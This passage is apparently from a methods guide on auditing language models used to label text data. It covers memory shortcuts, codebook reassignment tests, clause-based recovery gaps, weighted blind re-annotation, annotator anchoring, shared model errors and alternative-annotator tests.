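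Other texts gave no relevant information. One said only that Sheryl Crow likes walking and grows vegetables. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her occupation as entertainment, although the text could be about anyone of that name. It filled in the remembered occupation more often for celebrities than for made-up names, by 17.0 percentage points, and did the same for age group (14.9 points) and country (6.8 points). Names that shared only a first name or a surname with a celebrity had no effect, so the model was reacting to the particular person. The other two models filled in none of these three facts.

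Of the 359 occupations, age groups and countries that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied for celebrities' names in these texts, 354 (98.6%) were true of the celebrity. Wang and Song use this result to distinguish a label that is true from one that the text supports:

| | True of the celebrity | Not true of the celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| The text supports the label | Valid: the text describes the celebrity accurately | Valid: the text gives other facts, perhaps about a namesake |
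| The text does not support the label | Invalid: a memory shortcut | Invalid: an invention |

If the codebook asks what the text states, the correct label depends only on the text. Checking labels against an encyclopedia would accept labels the model took from memory and reject correct labels for a namesake. Human coders who recognise the name may make the same mistake as the model. A test for memory shortcuts therefore needs texts that contain names the model knows but don't state the answer.

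Some instructions made the problem worse. When Wang and Song added a warning that experts would check the labels and that "Annotators with low accuracy are removed from the project," the gap in occupation labels between celebrities and made-up names rose from 17.0 to 25.7 points. Promising a bonus for every specific label instead raised it from 17.0 to 29.3. The bonus rewards guessing, so its effect is unsurprising, but a team might add the warning hoping for more careful work. Wang and Song suggest that the model treated accuracy as being right about the world, since its unsupported labels remained about 98% true under both instructions.

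These results are fairly secure for the texts they cover. Wang and Song explored the data for 300 of the celebrities, fixed their hypotheses, and then tested them on the other 695, where the main effects on labels appeared again. They also resampled each celebrity together with the matching control names. But the texts were short and artificial, and the names were unusually famous. Real documents are longer and usually contain more evidence, so the rates could be quite different.

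A model may pass an audit of its labels and still fail one of its ratings. When Wang and Song asked for a leadership score from 1 to 10 based on a note with almost no information, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored celebrities' names 0.28 points higher than neutral names, which averaged only 1.08. An auditor should therefore test the same kind of output that the project uses.

Wang and Song tried two safeguards. The first was a reminder that the person in the text might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. The second, masking, replaced each name with a neutral placeholder. Both reduced the three effects in GPT-5.6 Luna to zero, and accuracy on occupation, age and country stayed at 99% or more where the text supplied the answer. Teams can also mask other cues when they repair labels.

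The reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender, which the texts indicated through pronouns, from 85.9% to 77.7%, partly because the model declined to answer more often. With masking, all three models were 100% accurate on gender, since only the pronouns were left to go by. Masking requires a program that finds names reliably, though, and it is unsuitable when the label should include the person's identity.

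A team can also label each text twice, with and without the name, and look at the items where the labels differ. This doubles the number of calls to the model. In Wang and Song's data, GPT-5.6 Luna's two labels differed on 12.5% of the items, and using the label made without the name for those items raised average accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%.

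## Testing whether the labelling model applies the definition

A matched-pair test works only if the auditor has a specific cue in mind. Without one, the auditor can change the codebook instead of the texts. If the model applies the written definitions, its labels should change when the definitions do.

Projects define the same word differently. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes such rallies. A model that relied on the everyday meaning of "protest" would label these rallies the same way under both codebooks and be wrong under one.

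### Reassigning the definitions

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) attaches every definition in a codebook to the wrong label name. For example, the definition of a rally might appear under MARCH, that of a march under PROTEST, and that of a protest under RALLY. The test moves each definition d_j from its own label ℓ_j to ℓ_π(j), where π is a permutation of the labels with π(j) ≠ j for every j.

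Suppose human coders labelled a news report RALLY. With the altered codebook, there are four possible outcomes:

- Definition: the model answers MARCH, the name that now has the definition of a rally.
- Original: the model answers RALLY, as if nothing had changed.
- Other: the model gives a different valid label, such as PROTEST.
- Invalid: the model gives no valid label.

In the main test, Mistral-7B labelled 1,000 texts from each of three datasets under ten different reassignments. These are the average results:

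| Texts | Definition | Original | Other | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News of protests in the United States | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

On the protest news, the model mostly labelled as if the definitions had not moved. The other two datasets are harder to interpret because most answers matched neither version of the codebook. The conflict between names and definitions may simply have made the model's answers unreliable.

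A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, followed the new definitions for 24.5% of the texts in each of the protest and Pakistan datasets, but for none of the manifesto sentences. It kept the original label for 45% to 57% of the texts, depending on the dataset. This test was smaller, with 200 texts per dataset and a single reassignment.

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on human labels from each dataset and repeated the test. Fine-tuning made both models better at the ordinary task, but it also made them keep the original label more often in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. The share of answers that followed the new definitions fell for both models on the protest news and rose reliably in only one combination, by 2 points. This is unsurprising, since the training examples all used the original names. A team that fine-tunes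 a model and later revises its codebook may therefore keep getting labels that fit the old one.

### What retrieved examples contribute

Another way to improve a labelling model is to include in its prompt the human-labelled texts most similar to the new one. Mishra and colleagues measured the benefit with F1, averaged over the categories and weighted by their size. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses members of a category or wrongly adds others. With these examples, Mistral-7B's score on the test set rose from 0.548 to 0.774 for the Pakistan reports and from 0.404 to 0.551 for the manifestos.

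To see where this gain came from, they chose the most common label among the same retrieved examples, without using a language model. This nearest-neighbour vote scored 0.760 and 0.515. Across the development and test sets, it recovered 74% to 93% of the gain on these two datasets, so most of the improvement did not require reading the codebook. They left the protest news dataset out of this calculation because its gain was too small.

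The labels on the examples also had a strong effect when they conflicted with the definitions. When every definition was reassigned but the examples kept their original labels, Mistral-7B scored below 0.03 against the new codebook on all three test sets. Relabelling the examples to match the new definitions raised the scores to between 0.49 and 0.70. The model could apply familiar label names with unfamiliar meanings when the examples did too, although it may just have been copying the labels of similar texts. An auditor who finds retrieved examples in a labelling prompt should check that people labelled them under the current codebook.

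### Why reassignment is a harsh test

These experiments used only small or older open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The task is also strange, and a human coder who had to call every rally a march would probably make mistakes sometimes. Mishra and colleagues did not test people for comparison.

The altered codebooks may also have contained contradictions. Mishra and colleagues moved each entry without rewriting it, and they used datasets that Halterman and Keith had prepared. In Halterman and Keith's codebook for Pakistan, the entry for riots begins "A riot is a violent clash". If this entry appeared under the name ASSASSINATION, a model that answered RIOT would still be following part of the entry.

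He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same difficulty in their independent test, reported in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*. They gave four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a codebook of 15 types of political event, such as threats, aid and protests. After they reassigned the category names to different definitions, the models' F1 was only 0.08 with a detailed codebook and 0.11 with a short one. For instance, one model still answered THREATEN for a report of a North Korean threat, although the definition of a threat was now under AID. But the instructions still used some of the original names in their old sense.

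The same models did much better when He and colleagues replaced the names with neutral ones, such as LABEL_1. F1 was 0.52 with the detailed codebook and 0.57 with the short one, but only 0.15 with one labelled example per category and no definitions. The models were clearly using the definitions when the names were uninformative. The conflict between the names and the definitions probably caused much of their failure after the reassignment.

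For this reason, neutral names make a fairer test. In the invented example, the auditor could call the two labels A and B, keep the definitions of refusal and non-refusal, and count how many labels change. If few do, the model does not depend on the word "refusal". However, it could still treat an apology as proof that an answer fits definition A, so the test does not rule out a surface-cue shortcut. A model that fails the test may be relying on the ordinary meaning of a name rather than on a surface cue.

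The auditor can also reverse the order of the entries, which should not change the labels. When He and colleagues did this with the detailed codebook, 21.2% of the labels changed. Accuracy only went from 61.9% to 62.5%, so a team that checked accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

### Splitting the codebook into yes/no questions

Pita proposes a test in which the auditor splits the definition into yes/no questions, called clauses, without changing its meaning. The model answers each clause separately and quotes the words that support its answer. A rule written in advance combines the answers into a label. The auditor compares these labels with the ones the model gives when it receives the whole codebook in a single prompt.

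Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, applies this to "authority", one of the concerns in moral foundations theory, which sorts moral judgements into a few basic kinds. A text expresses this concern if it takes a stance on obedience or hierarchy, or judges whether someone is fit to hold power. Mentioning a president is not enough, and neither is disagreeing with a policy. The rule uses four clauses:

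- D: Does the text refer to an authority, a person who holds authority, or the social order?
- A1: Does it take a stance for or against obedience, deference or order?
- A2: Does it judge the conduct, fitness or legitimacy of someone in power?
- A3: Does it take a stance on hierarchy, tradition or order as values?

The text receives the label "authority" if

(D and (A1 or A2)) or A3

Some invented sentences show how the rule works:

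| Sentence | D | A1 | A2 | A3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president will speak on Tuesday. | Yes | No | No | No | Not authority |
| The mayor's new parking charges are too high. | Yes | No | No | No | Not authority |
| That judge takes bribes and should be removed. | Yes | No | Yes | No | Authority |
| You should do what the police tell you. | Yes | Yes | No | No | Authority |
| A society that abandons its traditions has lost its way. | Yes | No | No | Yes | Authority |

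The complaint about parking mentions an official and has a negative tone, so a model that relied on those two cues would mislabel it. In the last sentence, A3 alone is enough to decide the label, so it would be the same if the model had answered no to D.

In Pita's earlier description, the method fits a weight for each clause to human labels. The fixed rule is stricter because a clause cannot gain weight merely by happening to predict those labels. Both versions require a construct whose parts are known in advance. Pita considers the method unnecessary for simple positive or negative sentiment, and unsuitable for categories that researchers develop from the data as they read.

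The recovery gap compares the two sets of labels:

recovery gap = F1 of the single prompt − F1 of the recombined clauses

Both scores use the same human labels and count only the positive category:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

In the invented example, the labelling model correctly identifies 620 refusals, misses 120 and wrongly labels 180 other items as refusals, so its F1 is 1,240 / 1,540 = 0.81. If prompting with each clause of the definition separately gave an F1 of only 0.50, the gap would be 0.31. Pita calls a gap of 0.10 or more open and a gap below 0.05 closed. An open gap is supposed to mean that part of the single prompt's score comes from something other than the definition.

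### The AMALIA results

AMALIA is a language model with 9 billion parameters that Portugal built with public money and released in July 2026. Pita tested it on 748 Reddit texts that another model had translated into European Portuguese, using human labels for the English originals. Two larger open models labelled the same texts:

| Model | Instructions | F1, single prompt | F1, recombined clauses | Recovery gap |
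|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA (9 billion parameters) | Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA (9 billion parameters) | English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

With Portuguese instructions, AMALIA's single prompt came within six points of models eight to thirteen times its size. Recombining its clauses recovered only about half of that performance. Pita piloted the test on 300 of the texts, then registered the hypotheses before testing the other 448. On those 448, the gap between the two methods was 0.358 (95% interval 0.287 to 0.434), so it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

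AMALIA's single-prompt score is close to what a program would get by labelling every text "authority". By Pita's counts, half of the 748 texts are positive, so that program would have an F1 of 0.667. AMALIA scored slightly higher with Portuguese instructions and slightly lower with English ones.

Pita also examined the mistakes made with the single prompt. AMALIA labelled 46 of the 448 texts as authority when the human annotators had unanimously rejected that label. A panel of readers attributed 36 of these labels (78%) to surface bases: 14 to general moral outrage, 10 to the mere presence of an authority figure, 8 to talk of equality, and 4 to no identifiable signal. They considered the other ten defensible.

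The readers were two copies of Claude Fable 5, one instructed to be charitable and the other sceptical, and a third pass settled their disagreements. They agreed on 63% of the texts before the third pass, and where they agreed, they judged 88% of the bases to be surface ones. But they had to guess from each text why AMALIA had made a mistake, and nobody tested those guesses by altering the supposed cues. The four errors with no identifiable signal are not really evidence of a surface cue, and without them the share is 70%. The panel also read 15 texts that AMALIA had correctly rejected, and judged that 14 of the rejections followed the definition. Pita reports no such reading of the texts that AMALIA correctly labelled "authority", so the basis of those labels is unknown.

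### What the recovery gap can show

A model may have an open gap because it uses a shortcut in the single prompt, or because it handles the clause questions badly. AMALIA certainly handled them badly. Clause D is meant to be very broad, covering rulers, police, parents, God and laws, yet AMALIA answered yes for only 17.9% of the 448 texts with Portuguese instructions. If about half of those texts are positive, as in the full set, the part of the rule that requires D could find at most 36% of the positives, however well AMALIA answered A1 and A2. Much of the gap could come from clause D alone.

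GPT-OSS-120B closed the gap on the same texts, so neither the translation nor the rule makes a large gap inevitable. This supports Pita's view that the problem lies mainly with AMALIA, but it does not show which of AMALIA's two sets of labels is wrong. GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage, because Pita had refined the clauses over seven rounds on the English texts and describes them as calibrated on a model of that size. Pita accepts that the clauses may be too fine-grained for a 9-billion-parameter model and did not adjust them for AMALIA.

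A closed gap is equally inconclusive about whether the labelling model applies the definition. Suppose the auditor in the invented example replaces the codebook with two questions: whether the answer declines the request, and whether it fulfils the request anyway. An answer counts as a refusal if the model's output is yes for the first question and no for the second. If this rule finds 700 of the 740 refusals and wrongly labels 60 other answers as refusals, its F1 is 1,400 / 1,500 = 0.93. The recovery gap is then −0.13, which counts as closed, even though the single prompt still mislabels two thirds of the apologetic answers that are not refusals.

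Pita similarly notes that a gap near zero shows that the model can apply the definition clause by clause, but not that it did so in the single prompt. The auditor should therefore read the texts on which the two sets of labels disagree. In the invented example, many of these texts would contain an apology, which would give the auditor a cue to vary. If the clause-by-clause labels also agree better with human labels, the team can label clause by clause from the start.

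### When models follow the wrong definition

Other evidence suggests that models do respond to definitions, even ones that are wrong for the task. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five datasets of toxic or hateful language, using both each dataset's own definition and definitions from the other datasets. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), by the same researchers, illustrates how such definitions differ with the remark "you are awful at this", which might count as toxic in an online game but is not hate speech, because it does not target a protected group.

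The share of texts the models marked as positive shifted in the expected direction. It was 7 to 12 percentage points too low with the two narrowest definitions, which required an attack on someone's identity, and 9 to 13 points too high with the two broadest. The models' confidence could not be used to detect the problem, because it averaged 88 out of 100 with the right definition and between 85 and 91 with the wrong ones.

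Average accuracy also barely changed with the definition. It was 82.0% with the right definition, 80.0% with wrong ones and 80.3% with none. But the choice of definition could matter a great deal for a single dataset. On Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on which wrong definition the models received.

Casanova and colleagues also report that extra instructions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made without them. They conclude that better prompts do not reliably fix a model's mistakes. But the 34.8% includes results from prompts that used definitions from other datasets, so it probably understates how often the right definition corrects errors.

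They suggest a quick check before labelling begins. The team asks the model to explain the concept in its own words, then measures how similar the explanation is to the codebook's definition. Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41. The check can help a team choose between models, but it doesn't show whether the chosen model applies the definition to any particular text.

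These results seem to contradict those of Mishra and colleagues, probably because the two studies changed the codebook in such different ways. The choice of models does not explain the difference, since both studies included Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. The Caltech definitions all described something that people might call toxic or hateful, so a model only had to adjust the boundary of a familiar idea. After a reassignment, the model had to use a familiar word for something else.

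The better results with neutral names fit this explanation. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) reports that supplied definitions helped more in specialised tasks than in general ones. This also fits, because a model probably has weaker prior associations with specialised terms.

Mishra and colleagues knew which label each text should receive under the new codebook, but Casanova and colleagues had no human labels for the substituted definitions. They could therefore measure how the share of positive labels changed, but not whether the right texts had changed label. A model could produce the same shift by becoming stricter whenever a definition sounded strict, without applying its details.

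An auditor can avoid both problems by changing one rule to a plausible alternative and working out beforehand which labels should change. In the invented example, one version of the codebook could count an answer that does only half of the task as a refusal, and another could not. The labels of half-finished answers should change, and the rest should stay the same. If the auditor includes half-finished answers with and without an apology, the test can also show whether the apology interferes with how the model applies the rule.

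## Re-annotating a sample by hand

Changing a cue or a codebook can show that a labelling model responds to the wrong thing, but not how many of its labels are wrong. To estimate that number, the auditor needs blind human labels for a sample of the items (blind re-annotation). A few hundred items can be enough if the auditor chooses them well.

### Drawing the sample

In the invented example, the model goes wrong most often on answers that apologise without refusing. A simple random sample of 200 answers would contain only about 24 of these. The auditor can't pick them out in advance, but can sort the 2,000 answers into four cells by apology and model label, then draw 50 answers at random from each. Suppose the annotators find these invented numbers of refusals:

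| Cell | Answers in the cell | Answers sampled | Refusals found | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, labelled refusal | 700 | 50 | 39 | 14 |
| Apology, labelled not refusal | 100 | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| No apology, labelled refusal | 100 | 50 | 40 | 2 |
| No apology, labelled not refusal | 1,100 | 50 | 5 | 22 |

The weight is the size of the cell divided by the number of answers sampled, so each sampled answer from the largest cell represents 22 answers. Among the apologetic answers that the model labelled as refusals, the annotators found 11 that were not refusals, which represent 11 × 14 = 154 answers. Among those it labelled as not refusals, they found 40 that were indeed not refusals, which represent 40 × 2 = 80. The model therefore mislabelled about two thirds of the apologetic answers that were not refusals:

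154 / (154 + 80) = 66%

The same calculation for answers without an apology gives 20 / (20 + 990) = 2%. The weights make a great difference to these rates:

| Error | With an apology | Without an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refusals labelled as refusals, weighted | 66% | 2% |
| Non-refusals labelled as refusals, unweighted | 22% | 18% |
| Refusals labelled as non-refusals, weighted | 4% | 58% |
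| Refusals labelled as non-refusals, unweighted | 20% | 11% |

Without the weights, the apology would seem to have little effect on false refusals, and missed refusals would seem more common with an apology than without one. So the auditor has to save each item's sampling probability along with its label.

The 66% estimate has a 95% interval of about ±12 percentage points, compared with about ±19 for a simple random sample of the same size. The 58% estimate is less certain, with an interval from about 37% to 75%, because it depends on five refusals that each represent 22 answers. One careless human label in that cell would move the 58% estimate by about five points. Any additional labels should come from this cell, where another 100 would narrow the interval to about ±12 points.

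For a cue such as length, the auditor can divide the texts into short, medium and long. Combining several cues produces too many cells, so it is better to use only the one or two that had the largest effects in earlier tests.

### Hiding the model's labels

Showing annotators the model's labels and asking them to correct the mistakes might save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this approach with 350 crowd workers and 7,000 annotations (the preprint counts 410 workers). Most of the experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five workers labelled each excerpt using a codebook of 20 themes, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. Three other groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, one as plain text, one as text that named AI as the source, and one as options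 already highlighted on the screen.

The overlap between the workers' themes and GPT-4's was 40% without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the conversations. Without suggestions, the workers found only four excerpts in which people said they based their decisions on data, compared with 19 when they had plain-text suggestions.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 labels against both sets of human labels. The average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as plain text. Workers who saw the suggestions took longer per excerpt, perhaps because they also had to rate them, but felt more confident in their answers.

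Some of the model's suggestions may have been right. People considering 20 themes can overlook one, and the workers' agreement on this subjective task was only low to medium. The experiment doesn't show which set of labels was better, and experts might be harder to influence than crowd workers. But once annotators have seen the model's labels, their labels are no longer an independent check on the model.

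Suppose that, in the invented sample, seeing the label "refusal" persuaded the annotators to accept 6 of the 11 false refusals with an apology. The estimated error rate would fall from 66% to 47%. To prevent this, the auditor should also shuffle the four cells together, since annotators could guess the label from a batch of 50 answers that all share it. The annotators should not know which cue the auditor suspects either.

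Some teams reveal the model's label only after a person has made a first judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) used this order for short sentences in 11 languages, labelled for what they suggest about the speaker, such as gender, age or diet. One annotator per language labelled the sentences independently. A senior expert then checked some of the cases where a model disagreed with the annotator, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

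This way, the team can benefit from the model's objections without the objections influencing the first judgement. An auditor who does the same should save both judgements and calculate the error rates from the first.

### Recording disagreement and doubt

At least two people should independently label each sampled item, using the codebook that the model received. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure with 100 excerpts from maths tutoring sessions. Two raters chose from five reasons for a student's wrong answer, such as a misunderstood concept or a slip in carrying out the right method. They could also answer "not applicable" if the excerpt contained too little information.

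The raters disagreed on 29 excerpts, which gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.588. They resolved these cases in about 90 minutes by going back to the transcripts and the codebook, without seeing any model's labels. The auditor should keep the raters' original labels as well as the agreed ones, because the agreed labels alone would not show how difficult the task was.

Annotators also need a way to record that they cannot tell. In the final human labels, 21 of the 100 excerpts were "not applicable", but each of the three models that Cohn and colleagues tested used that label for only 9 or 10. In one excerpt, the student's answer broke off mid-calculation, and all three models attributed this to a misunderstood concept. If the raters had been required to choose a reason every time, their labels could not have revealed this tendency.

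People differ in how readily they say they cannot tell. In *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025), four people relabelled 91 reader comments from German newspapers as hate speech or not, and marked any comment that needed more context. The four marked 18, 21, 42 and 45 comments. The codebook should therefore explain when to use this option. It can also separate kinds of doubt, as *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) did. Students labelling opinions in TED talks could choose "Uncertain", or "Ambiguous" when more than one category applied.

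The auditor should include any remaining doubt in the results. In the invented sample, suppose the annotators could not tell whether 5 of the 11 supposed false refusals with an apology were refusals. The error rate would be 51% if all five were refusals and 66% if none were, and the auditor should report both figures.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

Teams often save effort by relabelling only the items on which two sources disagree. Weber and colleagues did this with a test set of 1,592 German comments. People had written the original labels and GPT-4o was the system under test, but this method has the same problems when a model wrote the labels.

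The researchers had GPT-4o label every comment three times, took the majority answer, and found 314 comments where it differed from the original label. Three people relabelled these comments blind. The researchers dropped one comment because it was missing an annotation. The three people's majority vote changed the labels of 201 of the other 313 comments, 137 of them from "not hate speech" to "hate speech".

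Nobody rechecked the 1,278 comments on which GPT-4o and the original annotators agreed, so the review could not have found any insult that both had missed.

The review could also only help GPT-4o, because every changed label was changed to GPT-4o's answer. Its majority answers matched 80% of the original labels and, by construction, 93% of the revised ones. Weber and colleagues warn that their selective review may have biased the labels in GPT's favour. When they reran the models, GPT-4o's accuracy without examples in the prompt rose from 80.5% to 87.7%. The relabelling doesn't explain all the changes in the scores, because GPT-4o's answers also changed between runs. With four examples in the prompt, it labelled about 640 comments as hate speech in the new run, up from about 450.

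The review may have missed only a few clear errors. In the separate sample of 91 comments, all four annotators agreed on 51, and GPT-4o gave the same answer on all 51. That sample therefore contained no unanimous case in which GPT-4o and the original label were both wrong. But even if the 91 comments were a random sample, such cases could still make up about 3% of the whole test set, or some 50 comments.

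Gao and colleagues also sampled agreements, about one for every two disagreements. This makes it possible to find shared errors, but the sample still contains too many difficult cases to represent the whole dataset. The models they tested scored substantially higher on the larger test set from which part of the sample came, although most of that set still had its original labels. An error rate calculated from such a sample needs to be weighted before it can describe the whole dataset.

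### Why a second model is no substitute for people

Some designs go further and accept a label automatically whenever two models agree. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, used this method to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906, sending only the conflicts to a person. The models agreed on more than 85% of 13,595 fields. Yi argues that two models whose errors are independent will rarely both be wrong:

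P(both wrong) = ε₁ × ε₂

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the models' error rates. With rates of 8.7% and 4.4%, the result is about 0.4%. Yi also recommends that a person check a random sample of the accepted fields, in case the errors are not independent.

The method suits transcription, because two models that misread a name will usually misread it differently. With yes-or-no labels, two wrong answers are always the same. A shared shortcut also makes the models more likely to be wrong on the same answers. Suppose a second model in the invented example had the same error rates as the first for each combination of apology and true status, and the two models' errors were independent within each combination. Because they rely on the same cue, both would be wrong on about 163 of the 2,000 answers, compared with 45 (15% × 15% of 2,000) if their errors were fully independent. A person who reviewed only the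 conflicts would miss those 163 errors, which are more than half of the first model's 300.

Cohn and colleagues found evidence of such shared errors in their tutoring excerpts, using GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5:

| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| One model with another | 0.755 to 0.781 |
| One model with the agreed human labels | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| Majority vote of the three models with the agreed human labels | 0.568 |
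| The two human raters, before discussion | 0.588 |

Taking a majority vote did not help because the models tended to make the same mistake. Whatever the correct label was, their most common error was to label the student as having misunderstood a concept. A stronger Gemini model at its maximum reasoning setting reached 0.594, almost the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The study has only 100 excerpts, and the researchers deliberately included many from categories that were hard to tell apart. All three models received the same codebook and 17 worked examples, which may have pushed them towards the same answers. The models agreed with the final human labels about as well as the two raters had first agreed with each other, so they were not clearly worse than a single human rater. But a team that measured only the agreement between models would have greatly overestimated the labels' reliability.

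Schroeder and colleagues found a similar gap with older models. Llama 3.1 70B had an average F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. Both studies show that models from different companies can make the same mistakes, but neither shows that a surface cue caused them.

### The alternative annotator test

Human labels can also help a team decide whether a model may replace its annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares the model with each annotator in turn. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

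1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how well the model's label matches the labels of the remaining annotators, and how well the left-out annotator's label does.
2. Calculate ρ_model, the share of items on which the model matches them at least as well as the left-out annotator does, and ρ_person, the share on which the left-out annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
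3. Test whether ρ_model is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε. If it is, the model wins against that annotator. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model, and the suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for making several comparisons. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

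Suppose the auditor tries this on 100 of the invented answers with skilled annotators. The model does at least as well as the first annotator on 88 answers, and she does at least as well as the model on 92. The model is 4 points behind, but that is close enough to win with an allowance of 15 points.

In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompt. Results could vary within a dataset. On skin lesion images, for example, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

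A model can pass the test and still rely on a shortcut, because the test averages over all the items. In the invented example, suppose three experts label 300 random answers without a mistake. The model is wrong on 15% of the answers, so ρ_model is 0.85 and ρ_person is 1. The gap is smaller than the allowance of 0.2 for experts, and with 300 answers the difference is statistically significant, so the model beats all three. Yet it mislabels two thirds of the apologetic answers that are not refusals. The auditor should therefore run the test separately on items with and without the cue. The model would fail on the answers with an apology, where its error rate of 22.5% exceeds the allowance.

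Calderon and colleagues describe a similar weakness. In one set of ratings, the majority of experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency with the source, so a model that always gave the top score would pass. They suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. They also warn that a model passes more easily when it is compared with weak annotators, so researchers should always report agreement between annotators.

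The original test requires the same annotators to label all the items, which is often impractical. A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, the test allows the model to increase disagreement by at most 10%. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 35% of the combinations passed with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 47% passed when each model used its best prompt.

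One of the datasets, a set of images, also had independent correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate models when the annotators are accurate, as they were here (94% on average). But Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the model shares with people.

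### When the people are wrong

Blind annotators make mistakes, and models can sometimes help to find them. In the German study, all three annotators agreed with GPT-4o rather than the original label on 107 comments. *WhoSaidIt* also reports that models helped to identify cases that annotators had overlooked, although the models remained sensitive to surface cues. According to *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), the more confidently a group of models disagrees with a dataset's label, the more likely the label is to be wrong. In Yi's project, one reviewer accidentally left a whole entry blank, which went unnoticed until a second check.

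A model's confident disagreement with a label is a good reason to recheck the item. To avoid favouring the model, the auditor should recheck a random sample of the items where the model agrees with the label in the same way.

The annotators' training also matters. In the study of TED talks, the student annotators agreed poorly with one another, and the models' labels were closer to a trained linguist's than the students' were. Most of the students were not native English speakers, and they had no formal rounds of discussion to resolve disagreements. If an auditor checked a model against labels like these, many of its apparent errors could be the annotators' mistakes.

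People can rely on the same cue as the model. The auditor can check for this with the matched pairs used to test the model. Some annotators label an answer with an inserted apology, and others label the same answer without it. If the two groups' labels differ as much as the model's labels for the two versions, the auditor cannot use the human labels to detect the shortcut.

Some constructs may have no single right label. Omar and colleagues analysed a dataset in which people of different ages, education levels, genders and ethnic groups judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe. Four models passed the test when all the annotators were pooled. When the researchers tested each demographic group separately, three of the four models failed the test for the Latinx group.

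In such cases, a majority vote can make a minority's judgement look like an error. If the sample includes enough people from each group, the auditor can instead use each group's labels separately to calculate the error rates with and without the cue. A difference that appears for every group is stronger evidence of a shortcut than one that depends on whose labels the auditor uses.

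## Repairing labels used to score or train models

Once blind human labels show that a model's errors depend on a cue, the team has to repair the model's labels or stop using them. The right repair depends partly on whether the labels are used to score other systems or to train them.

### Scores that reward the shortcut

In the invented example, suppose the team uses the 2,000 labels to compare two programs that detect refusals. One program never makes a mistake, and the other only checks for an apology. The apology checker matches 90% of the labels and the perfect program matches 85%, so the team would choose the apology checker, even though it classifies only 79% of the answers correctly.

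The ranking reverses because the model's errors follow the cue. If the same number of errors were random, the perfect program would still score higher, with 85% against about 70%.

Errors unrelated to any cue can still make a good system look poor. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation* (2025) simulated this for systems that detect disease, scored against labels that a language model had extracted from radiology reports. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and that the labels include all of them plus 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients. A perfect detector finds the 1,000 real cases but appears to miss 900 others:

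apparent sensitivity = 1,000 / 1,900 = 53%

The paper's abstract gives this result for labels that mislabel 5% of healthy patients, but that error rate would give 69%. When a disease is common, the main problem is that the labels miss sick patients, so a good detector that flags them appears to raise false alarms.

The simulation assumed that the labelling errors were independent of the detectors' errors, so it mostly underestimated the detectors' performance. A shortcut shared by the labels and a detector has the opposite effect, because the detector's mistakes are counted as correct when they match mistakes in the labels.

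### What a student model learns

A model trained on another model's labels is often called a student. In the invented example, a student that copied the labelling model exactly would score 100% on new answers labelled by that model, but only 85% of its labels would be correct. The difference would show up only on a test set with human labels.

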